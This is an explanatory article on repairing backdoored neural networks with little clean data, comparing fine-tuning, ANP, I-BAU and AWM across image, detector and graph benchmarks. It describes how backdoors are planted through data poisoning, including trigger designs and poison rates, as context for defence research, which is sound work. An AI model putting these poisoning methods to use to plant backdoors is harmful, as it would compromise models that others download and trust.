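# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks with Little Clean Data

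## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender do with a few clean examples?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a slight distortion of a picture or, in a language model, a phrase. On other inputs the network behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on a US street sign classifier, which labelled stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker.

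Backdoors usually enter through data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a network learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from "availability" poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs. Operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard performance metrics, but a backdoor barely changes those metrics because it affects only a small set of inputs.

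The threat exists because many users don't train their own networks. Gu and colleagues describe a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. The user tests the network's accuracy on private examples and accepts it if the score meets a target. A malicious trainer only has to meet that target, and can do so without seeing those examples.

### A backdoored network, step by step

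A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results together with another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ. Layer i therefore computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

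Wu and Wang (2021) give a typical example in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as plane, bird and frog, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They took 5% of the training images from the nine classes other than "plane", stamped a 3×3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom right corner of each, and relabelled them all as planes. The stamp covers less than 1% of the picture. On the full training set, with 5,000 images per class, this moves 250 images out of each of the nine classes and increases "plane" to 7,250.

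They then trained a ResNet-18 on the result. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. The shortcuts make deep networks easier to train, and backdoor researchers usually test on networks from the ResNet family. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights in ResNet-18.

The finished network labelled 93.73% of ordinary test images correctly. When the checkerboard was added to images from the other nine classes, the network labelled 99.97% of them as planes. Ordinary training produced this behaviour because every training image with the checkerboard was labelled "plane", so learning to link the two lowered the loss with almost no harm to performance on the other images.

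### Two measures, and two ways to count

Those two percentages are the standard measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it gives the attacker's label. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, so a clean accuracy of 93.73% means that the model labels 9,373 images correctly. An attack success rate of 99.97% means that it labels about 8,997 of the 9,000 non-plane images as "plane" when the checkerboard is added.

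Suppose a defender repairs the network, and it then labels only 90 of those 9,000 triggered images as "plane". The attack success rate is now 1%. Some researchers stamp the trigger on all 10,000 test images, including the 1,000 that really are planes. A network without a backdoor labels most of those as planes with or without the trigger. If the repaired network does so for 950 of them, the count is 1,040 out of 10,000, and its attack success rate becomes 10.4%.

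Early papers calculated the attack success rate in two ways. Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defined it over backdoor inputs without excluding any class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used only test images outside the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Wu and Wang also exclude the target class, so their ideal score is close to 0%. Chai and Chen include it in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022). They expect a clean model with c classes to score about 1/c, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, and they count a repair as successful if the score falls below 1.5/c, or 15%.

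For a test set with equal classes, a short formula converts one score into the other:

inclusive rate = ((c − 1)/c) × A + (1/c) × r

Here A is the rate without the target class, and r is the share of triggered target-class images that the model still labels as the target. With r at 95%, Chai and Chen's 15% ceiling on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an A of about 6%. A score of 11% can therefore mean a nearly perfect repair in a paper that includes the target class and an incomplete one in a paper that excludes it. Under the inclusive count, a score far below 10% is not a good result, because it means that the network no longer recognises many of the triggered planes. Before repair, both counts are close to 100%, so a reader cannot tell from the "before" column which one a paper uses.

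### The attacks and datasets used in tests

Five attacks recur in the experiments on repair:

- BadNets stamps the same visible patch on every poisoned image, as in the example above.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image; Wu and Wang's version is random noise at 20% strength.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed, bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warp.
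- Input-Aware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- Clean-label attacks, such as that of Turner and colleagues, poison only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

The last of these addresses a practical weakness of BadNets, whose wrong labels are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used it to rank the images in a training set by how suspicious their labels looked. The set had 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned with wrong labels, and the 300 or so most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones. Keeping the correct labels on poisoned images made the attack ineffective, because the network could classify them by their content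 with little need for the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly so that their content was harder to learn from, which made the attack effective.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must control. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack as data poisoning, which only requires the attacker to add examples to the training set. WaNet and Input-Aware require control of the training process. WaNet's training, for instance, includes randomly warped images with correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to only one particular warp. A defender who downloads a trained network from a stranger has to allow for both kinds of attack.

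The poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker altered, can be very low. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 to exceed 90% attack success. Most tests of defences use higher rates. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that 1% and 5% were the most common.

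The same review found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Most of what researchers know about repair therefore comes from tests on small images and old triggers.

Whether a clean set is "small" also depends on the dataset. The clean set consists of the trustworthy examples the defender holds. Its size, the data budget, needs to be stated as a number of examples, as examples per class, and as a share of the original training set.

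| Dataset | Classes | Training images | 1% of the training set | One image per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 600 (60 per class) | 10 (0.02%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 500 (50 per class) | 10 (0.02%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 39,209 | 392 (about 9 per class) | 43 (0.11%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 (5 per class) | 100 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | over 1 million | over 10,000 (over 10 per class) | 1,000 (under 0.1%) |

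The GTSRB figure comes from Chai and Chen. Nguyen and Tran give 39,252 in both of their papers. The difference is exactly one image per class, which is probably a counting error and doesn't affect anything here.

### What the defender has

The defender in this literature can inspect and change every weight in the network and has a small set of clean examples. Chai and Chen specify that the defender has no access to the full original training data and does not know the target class, or even whether the network contains a backdoor. The defender also does not know the trigger.

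A defender who repairs every downloaded network will repair many healthy ones, and any accuracy lost in those cases brings no benefit. The defender also cannot measure the attack success rate, because that requires the trigger. Researchers can report it because they planted the backdoor themselves. Someone repairing a real network can check clean accuracy on examples not used in the repair, but has to trust that the backdoor is gone.

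Abad and colleagues call a trusted set of clean examples a standard assumption in the field. But they argue that people who download a model from a public repository can rarely obtain clean images from its original training set, and can more realistically hope for similar images from elsewhere. Wu and Wang do give the defender images from the original source. They trained the backdoored networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and drew the defender's examples, usually 500 images, from the remaining 10%.

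The safest course would be to discard the suspect network and train another. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual obstacles: limited access to the original data, the cost of computing, and the constraints of a system already in use. The clean set is too small to train a new network well. With five hundred images, a ResNet-18 has 22,000 weights for every image, so it can memorise the peculiarities of those images. It then scores well on them and badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. The suspect network was trained on tens of thousands of images that the defender does not have. Repair aims to remove the backdoor while keeping the benefit of that training.

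### Changing enough, but not too much

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on new data, here the clean set. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. The learning rate sets the size of each step, so a high rate can move the weights far from their starting values in a few steps, while a low rate keeps them close.

Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard average and spread. It then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel, meaning all the outputs that one filter produces across the image. A repair method can therefore change a good deal of the network's behaviour by adjusting a few thousand of these scales and shifts, without changing the millions of weights.

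Fine-tuning on clean images can leave a backdoor in place. The clean set contains no triggers, and the backdoored network already labels most clean images correctly, so minimising the loss does little directly to change the weights that carry the backdoor. Wu and Wang describe the neurons involved as dormant on clean inputs, with outputs close to zero. Gu and colleagues had earlier retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy on the new task by 25% on average.

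Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate weakens the backdoor more, but it also does more damage to the rest of what the network has learned. Wu and Wang fine-tuned their checkerboard network on 500 clean images at two learning rates. At 0.01, the attack success rate fell from 99.97% to 11.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.48%. At 0.02, the attack success rate fell to 2.95% and clean accuracy to 87.23%.

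Every repair has to change the network enough to break the link between trigger and target class, but little enough to preserve accuracy that a small clean set could never rebuild. Some methods try to improve this trade-off by switching off a few neurons or reducing selected weights, others by changing how fine-tuning moves the weights. How well they can work depends first on the size of the clean set.

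## How much clean data does backdoor removal need?

Papers on backdoor removal usually state the amount of clean data they use as a percentage of the original training set, commonly 1%, 5% or 10%. Because datasets differ in size, the same percentage often means a different number of images, so comparing results across datasets requires converting the percentages to image counts.

### What the percentages mean in images

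This table adds budgets of 5% and 0.1% to the earlier figures for 1%. Its last column shows the budget a defender would need to have 50 images per class.

| Dataset | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (250 per class) | 500 (50 per class) | 50 (5 per class) | 500 (1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (25 per class) | 500 (5 per class) | 50 (one for every two classes) | 5,000 (10%) |
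| GTSRB | 1,960 (about 46 per class) | 392 (about 9 per class) | 39 (less than one per class) | 2,150 (5.5%) |
| ImageNet-1K | about 64,000 (64 per class) | about 12,800 (13 per class) | about 1,280 (1.3 per class) | 50,000 (3.9%) |

The GTSRB figures are averages. Its classes differ in size, so a random 1% sample can contain very few examples of a rare sign.

Using the same percentage of clean data on every dataset can hide a large difference in difficulty. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gave every defence 1% of the clean samples on each dataset, which is 50 images per class on CIFAR-10 but five on CIFAR-100. If a method does worse on CIFAR-100, that may be because it had fewer examples per class.

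Checking even a small percentage of a large dataset by hand is a lot of work. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of ImageNet-6k, a web-scale dataset in which 1% is over 78,000 images. The entire GTSRB dataset has fewer images than that.

### From 5,000 images to 50

Chai and Chen compared three repair methods on CIFAR-10 with 5,000, 500, 200, 100 and 50 clean images. They poisoned 5% of the training set and tested two networks, ResNet-18 and a small VGG. VGG is an older design without shortcut connections, and this version has only six convolutional layers. The three methods were:

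- I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, simulates a trigger and fine-tunes the network's weights against it.
- ANP, Wu and Wang's method, switches off neurons that appear to carry the backdoor.
- AWM, Chai and Chen's own method, uses a mask to shrink individual weights.

The next table shows Chai and Chen's results on ResNet-18 for two attacks, BadNets and Trojan-SQ. Trojan-SQ also uses a square patch, but the attacker optimises its pixels to excite chosen neurons. Each cell gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent. The attack success rate includes images from the target class, so about 10% is ideal and anything below 15% counts as a successful repair. Before repair, the BadNets network scored 87.83 / 97.90 and the Trojan-SQ network scored 88.27 / 99.61.

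| Clean images | BadNets: I-BAU | BadNets: ANP | BadNets: AWM | Trojan-SQ: I-BAU | Trojan-SQ: ANP | Trojan-SQ: AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.41 / 11.26 | 85.56 / 10.18 | 86.94 / 10.46 | 86.34 / 9.38 | 87.30 / 10.66 | 87.08 / 11.21 |
| 500 | 84.88 / 35.61 | 83.39 / 11.15 | 83.56 / 12.11 | 81.08 / 10.38 | 85.34 / 9.34 | 86.30 / 10.34 |
| 200 | 82.38 / 83.89 | 83.52 / 11.53 | 84.26 / 10.90 | 75.72 / 99.94 | 82.72 / 10.51 | 85.38 / 9.41 |
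| 100 | 78.80 / 97.82 | 81.48 / 11.42 | 83.57 / 11.10 | 66.38 / 93.82 | 80.28 / 7.42 | 85.68 / 10.32 |
| 50 | 73.84 / 98.92 | 81.09 / 11.21 | 80.46 / 11.42 | 39.83 / 98.80 | 69.68 / 9.29 | 80.78 / 8.48 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the training set, but it matters a great deal with 50. After I-BAU with 50 images, the Trojan-SQ network misclassifies most ordinary images, and the trigger still works almost every time. ANP removes both backdoors at every amount of clean data tested, but accuracy on Trojan-SQ drops by almost 19 points. With AWM, accuracy drops by about seven points on each attack.

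Chai and Chen also tested Trojan-WM, whose trigger resembles a watermark, and two barely visible triggers called l₀-inv and l₂-inv. Averaging the clean accuracy over all five attacks, and counting how many of the five repairs succeeded, gives a broader view:

| Clean images | ResNet-18: I-BAU | ResNet-18: ANP | ResNet-18: AWM | VGG: I-BAU | VGG: ANP | VGG: AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.8% (5 of 5) | 85.9% (3 of 5) | 86.9% (5 of 5) | 82.2% (5 of 5) | 68.2% (4 of 5) | 83.0% (5 of 5) |
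| 500 | 81.2% (4 of 5) | 83.5% (2 of 5) | 85.2% (5 of 5) | 79.0% (5 of 5) | 66.9% (3 of 5) | 79.3% (4 of 5) |
| 200 | 78.3% (0 of 5) | 83.1% (2 of 5) | 84.5% (4 of 5) | 75.9% (4 of 5) | 63.4% (3 of 5) | 78.1% (3 of 5) |
| 100 | 74.1% (0 of 5) | 79.4% (2 of 5) | 83.4% (5 of 5) | 74.2% (0 of 5) | 49.6% (2 of 5) | 75.1% (4 of 5) |
| 50 | 63.2% (0 of 5) | 72.6% (4 of 5) | 78.9% (4 of 5) | 71.0% (0 of 5) | 47.9% (3 of 5) | 73.3% (4 of 5) |

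The ranking changes on the small VGG, whose accuracy averaged 86.1% before repair. ANP keeps less accuracy there with 5,000 images than I-BAU does with 50. Chai and Chen attribute this to the network's size, because ANP removes whole channels and a small network has few to spare. I-BAU, the weakest method on ResNet-18 at small budgets, nearly matches AWM's accuracy on VGG. It also needs fewer images there. Its successes fall from four to none between 500 and 200 images on ResNet-18, and the same drop comes between 200 and 100 on VGG. I-BAU therefore seems to have a minimum budget that depends on the network.

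AWM has the highest average accuracy in every row, but the people who tested it also designed it. It is weak against l₀-inv on VGG, where the attack success rate is still 20.54% with 500 images and 45.36% with 50.

Attack success rates are sometimes lower when less clean data is available. Against Trojan-WM on ResNet-18, ANP leaves an attack success rate of 38.48% with 5,000 images and 66.30% with 200, but only 9.33% with 50. Clean accuracy also fell from 83.43% with 200 images to 70.52% with 50, so ANP probably cut so much out of the network that it removed the backdoor too, rather than getting better at finding the right neurons.

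### How I-BAU works

A trigger is usually one pattern that works on almost any image. A defender who doesn't have the real trigger can search for another pattern with the same property, then train the network to ignore it. Each round of I-BAU has three steps:

1. Start with a blank pattern δ, the same size as an image.
2. Add δ to all the clean images and adjust it in small steps to increase the network's loss, while keeping δ below a size limit C. The defender doesn't know the target class, so this step looks for a pattern that causes mistakes of any kind.
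3. Keep δ on the images and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the correct labels.

The next round starts from a blank pattern again and searches for whatever still fools the updated network. In symbols, I-BAU looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) ], where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of clean images, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f_θ is the network and L is the loss. Adversarial training, a standard defence against small disturbances that make networks misclassify images, solves a similar problem but finds a separate δ for each image. I-BAU uses one δ for all images because a backdoor usually has the same trigger on every image.

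Step 3 has a complication. When the weights change, the most harmful pattern changes as well, so a weight update that works against the current δ may do little against the next one. Zeng and colleagues take this into account by computing the direction of the update as

∇_θ H(δ, θ) + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H(δ, θ)

The term before the plus sign is the effect of the weights on the loss while δ stays fixed. The term after it is the effect of δ shifting in response to the weights. Computing ∂δ/∂θ exactly would take too much computation, so I-BAU approximates it. Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure that alternated between an existing pattern-search algorithm and ordinary fine-tuning. They ran it 20 times, and the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU was much steadier, and on CIFAR-10 it needed about seven seconds on average to bring the rate below 20%.

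### Why I-BAU degrades

Chai and Chen blame the fine-tuning in step 3, which can change any weight and, on a small clean set, damages information that the network needs for ordinary images. This explains the lost accuracy but not why the backdoor survives.

This may be partly because a few images reveal little about the trigger. Many patterns, including some unrelated to the backdoor, can make the network misclassify 50 particular images. The network can also lower its loss by memorising those 50 images with δ on them, without learning to ignore triggers in general.

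Zeng and colleagues' theory points the same way. For linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ξ

error on new triggered images ≤ R + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

R is the share of clean images that, with the trigger added, the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. C_θ limits the size of the weights and χ the size of an image. The two terms after R shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting the clean set from 5,000 images to 50 makes them ten times larger. At 95% confidence (ξ = 0.05), the last term alone is about 5 percentage points with 5,000 images and 52 with 50. With 50 images, good results on the clean set therefore guarantee very little about new images, though a classifier may do far better than this worst case. Zeng and colleagues prove a more complicated bound for neural networks, which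 also tightens as n grows.

AWM also simulates a single trigger from the same few images, yet it usually removes the backdoor, so a poor simulation can't be the whole problem. AWM can only shrink the network's existing weights, whereas I-BAU can move them in any direction, which makes memorising easier. This plausibly explains the different results, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

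I-BAU sometimes works with only 100 images. In Zeng and colleagues' own test against Trojan-WM, using that many images and a small VGG, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.96% to 4.00% and clean accuracy from 84.92% to 76.9%. Chai and Chen tested I-BAU against the same attack on the same type of network, also with 100 images, and got an attack success rate of 30.25% and a clean accuracy of 81.02%.

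Zeng and colleagues used a poison rate of 20% in their test, and Chai and Chen used 5%. This is probably not the main reason their results differed, because I-BAU still worked when Zeng and colleagues lowered the rate to 5% and then 0.5%. However, they appear to have used a larger clean set for those runs. Chai and Chen's network kept more of its accuracy, so their repair may have changed the network less.

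### Budgets for object detectors and graph networks

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. A backdoor can make it mislabel an object that carries the trigger, or miss the object entirely. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) adapted fine-tuning against simulated triggers to both kinds of attack. They froze the backbone, which extracts features from the picture, and trained only the rest of the detector.

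Their largest budget was about 5% of the training data, or 500 pictures from Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) and 100 from MTSD (street scenes with traffic signs). They also tested 2.5% and 1.25%, so the smallest clean sets had about 125 pictures from Pascal VOC and 25 from MTSD, though one picture can contain several objects to learn from.

With the preferred method, the median attack success rate on Pascal VOC rose from 16.3% to 23.9% and then 26.9% as the clean-data budget shrank. The detectors kept 90.0% of their original clean score at the largest budget and 86.2% at the smallest. The share of triggered objects that they still labelled correctly fell further, from 67.6% to 54.3%. On MTSD, the median attack success rate rose from 3.7% to 15.1% and then fell to 10.8%, so small differences between budgets on that dataset probably mean little.

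These results show a gradual decline, unlike I-BAU's sudden collapse on CIFAR-10, but 25 pictures were not enough for every method. With 100 MTSD pictures, Dunnett and colleagues' other way of simulating triggers did nearly as well as their preferred one, leaving a median attack success rate of 5.9%, but with 25 pictures the median was 43.3%. Even the preferred method struggled against attacks that make objects disappear on Pascal VOC, where the median was 37.9% with the full budget.

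Graph neural networks, which classify structures of linked points such as molecules, appear to need a larger percentage of clean data than these detectors. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning needed 20% clean data to bring the attack success rate below 25%, and that distillation needed 15%. In distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal signals.

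The experiment used PROTEINS, a dataset of only 1,113 graphs in two classes. If the percentages refer to the whole dataset, 20% is about 223 graphs and 15% about 167. Although 20% sounds like a lot, it is less than half as many examples as 1% of CIFAR-10.

The 15% and 20% figures also hold only for GIN, one of the three network designs in the test. Fine-tuning with 20% clean data left an attack success rate of 22.86% on GIN, 38.93% on GAT and 63.42% on GCN. Distillation with 15% left rates of 23.44%, 31.58% and 47.70%, respectively. No amount of clean data tested was enough for either method on GCN, and distillation did worse there with 20% than with 15%.

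Zhang and colleagues' own method, GraphNAD, is a form of distillation that also compares how signals change between layers. With 3% clean data, it reduced the attack success rate on PROTEINS to about 1.5% for each of three attacks. It is unclear how many graphs that 3% represents, because Zhang and colleagues define it once as a share of the whole dataset, which would be 33 graphs, and once as a share of the test set, which would be about seven.

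### Losing accuracy and keeping the backdoor

A repair with too little clean data can damage the network's ordinary performance or leave the backdoor in place, and which happens first depends on the method.

On ResNet-18, the backdoor usually survives I-BAU while accuracy is still tolerable. In the clearest case, from Chai and Chen's tests on GTSRB, a network with the Trojan-WM backdoor labelled 98.49% of ordinary signs correctly after I-BAU with 500 images, but the attack still succeeded 72.12% of the time. Plain fine-tuning also fails to remove backdoors from object detectors. After Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on 500 clean images from Pascal VOC, the detectors kept 98.1% of their clean score, but the median attack success rate was 94.5%.

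ANP on the small VGG tends to lose accuracy first, as does SAU, which *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) introduced. SAU resembles I-BAU, but it creates a separate disturbance for each image and looks for disturbances that fool the original network and the partly repaired one in the same way. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate to between 1% and 3% with 2,500, 1,000, 500 and 50 images, but clean accuracy fell from 91.32% to 90.24%, 89.24%, 83.04% and 67.86% respectively. I-BAU and SAU both fine-tune against simulated attacks, yet with 50 images I-BAU left the BadNets backdoor almost untouched, while SAU removed it but lost 23 percentage points of clean accuracy. The two tests used different versions of ResNet-18 and different poison rates, so the exact cause of the difference is unclear.

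When Zeng and colleagues tested defenses against Trojan-WM with 100 images, some failed to remove the backdoor and some greatly reduced clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger separately for each class, kept 84.10% clean accuracy but left the attack success rate at 99.92%. NAD, an earlier distillation method, reduced the attack success rate to 5.76%, but clean accuracy fell to 36.14%. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, did badly on both measures, with 73.00% clean accuracy and a 97.80% attack success rate.

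The network's design matters too. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 5% of PROTEINS, GCN kept an accuracy of 71.84% and an attack success rate of 84.37%. GIN's attack success rate fell to 42.45%, but its accuracy fell to 59.65%, about the same as the 59.6% it would score by always guessing the larger of the two classes.

A surviving backdoor is worse for a defender than a loss of accuracy, because clean examples can reveal the loss of accuracy but not a hidden trigger. Even accuracy is hard to check with a very small clean set. A defender who has 50 images and holds out ten for testing can measure accuracy only in steps of ten percentage points.

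### Is there a general minimum?

These experiments don't support a general minimum. The highest requirement comes from *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, which describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose among many target classes. Fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean training data (512,466 images, or about 512 per class) to remove it completely from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K while losing no more than 2% accuracy. At the other extreme, AWM removed four of five backdoors from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five images per class. The datasets, attacks and methods all differ, so neither figure is much help in estimating what another defender would need.

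Changing the method can matter more than collecting much more data. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022) compared four defences against six attacks. Its own method, ARGD, cut the average attack success rate to 3.58% with 1% clean data. The other three, including ordinary fine-tuning and NAD, left higher average rates even with 20%.

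The amount of clean data recommended for a dataset also depends on the method. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) found that its method removed backdoors on GTSRB with 1% of the training data, about 392 images, but clean accuracy fell from 94.23% to 70.17%. It recommends at least 5%, about 1,960 images, for datasets as complex as GTSRB. In Chai and Chen's tests on the same dataset, with only 100 images, ANP kept ResNet-18's clean accuracy above 97% and attack success rates below 10% against all six attacks.

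Theory doesn't give a minimum either. The guarantees in Zeng and colleagues' bounds get stronger as the clean set grows, but the bounds don't show that repair must fail below a certain size.

With 500 clean images, I-BAU and AWM succeeded in 18 of 20 tests on CIFAR-10. The tests covered two networks and five attacks, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by an average of three to seven points.

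## Why does fine-tuning a whole network on few examples cost accuracy?

The higher learning rate removed more of the checkerboard backdoor but also reduced the network's accuracy more. Wu and Wang ran the same test against six attacks, five times each, using 500 clean images and learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02.

The six attacks were BadNets, Blend, the clean-label attack, two versions of Input-Aware, and SIG. In the one-target version of Input-Aware, the trigger makes the network classify every image as a "plane". In the all-to-all version, it makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one. SIG adds a wave pattern to 80% of the training images in the target class and leaves their labels correct.

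Each cell gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent. An attack success rate of 0% is ideal here.

| Attack | Before repair | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 / 99.97 | 90.48 / 11.70 | 87.23 / 2.95 |
| Blend | 94.82 / 100.0 | 92.12 / 47.17 | 88.98 / 10.20 |
| Input-Aware, one target | 93.89 / 98.49 | 88.68 / 0.99 | 84.85 / 1.70 |
| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 94.10 / 92.88 | 89.06 / 1.36 | 83.77 / 1.83 |
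| Clean-label | 93.78 / 99.94 | 91.26 / 12.51 | 88.25 / 1.17 |
| SIG | 93.64 / 94.26 | 91.19 / 0.40 | 88.63 / 0.39 |

Doubling the learning rate raised the average loss of clean accuracy from 3.53 to 7.04 points. The higher rate improved backdoor removal most against Blend. Against SIG and both versions of Input-Aware, the lower rate had already removed the backdoor, and the higher one only reduced accuracy by another 2.6 to 5.3 points. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether the higher rate is needed.

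The Blend result at 0.02 is also less reassuring than its average. The five runs had a mean attack success rate of 10.20% and a standard deviation of 20.64 points. Success rates can't be negative, so five with that mean can only vary this much if one accounts for nearly the whole total. The trigger probably still worked about half the time in one run and hardly at all in the other four.

Wu and Wang repeated the test with 5,000 and 50 images. The next table averages their results over the six attacks.

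| Clean images | Accuracy lost at 0.01 | Attack success at 0.01 | Accuracy lost at 0.02 | Attack success at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.9 points | 2.1% | 8.7 points | 1.7% |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 12.4% | 7.0 points | 3.0% |
| 50 | 5.1 points | 43.6% | 14.5 points | 24.2% |

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 was worse on both measures with 50 images than with 500. But at both learning rates, the network lost more accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500, so a smaller clean set doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Wu and Wang suspect that a network fits 500 images very easily and so keeps more of its original behaviour. Once it fits them, further training barely changes the weights, whereas with 5,000 images the weights keep changing. If that is right, accuracy depends on how far the weights move as well as on the number of images.

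### Why small steps leave the backdoor in place

Image classifiers usually learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to that label's output score has magnitude 1 − p. For an image that the network gets right with 99.9% confidence, the magnitude is therefore 0.001, which is 1/500 of its value for an image at 50%.

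A network with 93.73% clean accuracy mislabels about 31 of 500 new images. During fine-tuning, those 31 and a few others that it labels correctly but with low confidence cause most of the weight changes. None of them contains the trigger. At a low learning rate, the network can correct them with small changes to its weights, after which the loss is close to zero and the weights almost stop changing.

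Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined where fine-tuning ends up. They drew a straight line through weight space from the backdoored network to its fine-tuned version and carried on in the same direction:

θ(t) = θ_start + t × (θ_tuned − θ_start)

The network at t = 0 is the original, the one at t = 1 is the fine-tuned network, and the one at t = 2 is twice as far from the original as the fine-tuned one. The experiments covered four attacks and used all the available clean data, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. At t = 1, clean accuracy had improved, but the trigger still worked for every attack except BadNets. A little beyond t = 1, the attack success rate fell sharply with hardly any effect on the clean loss.

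Their explanation is a short calculation. Training on poisoned data leaves the network at a low point of the backdoor loss, which measures how far its outputs on triggered images are from the attacker's label. Near a low point the slope is zero, so the rise depends on the curvature H:

rise in backdoor loss ≈ (t²/2) × (θ_tuned − θ_start)ᵀ H (θ_tuned − θ_start)

Moving twice as far along the line therefore raises the backdoor loss about four times as much, and a very short move barely raises it. This approximation holds only near the starting point. Wei and colleagues warn that moving a network far from its original weights can make it overfit a small clean set.

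Plain fine-tuning removed backdoors less effectively in later tests than in Wu and Wang's. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, with only 0.5% or 1% of the training data poisoned. Over four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 89.94% to 74.36% and clean accuracy from 94.68% to 92.61%. For BadNets with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 99.83%, compared with 11.70% in Wu and Wang's test. Part of the difference may come from the poison rate, which was 5% in Wu and Wang's test. Min and colleagues also concentrated on settings that kept accuracy at around 92%, whereas the accuracy of Wu and Wang's BadNets network dropped to 90.48%.

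Fine-tuning can improve clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tested an attack that directly alters the weights of a network's fully connected layers. The defender fine-tuned those layers on about 500 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. In a small convolutional network, one pass through the images raised clean accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% measured before the attack. The attack success rate stayed above 99% through all 20 passes. Results were similar for a vision transformer, but in ResNet-18 the attack success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3%.

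### How large steps overwrite what the network knows

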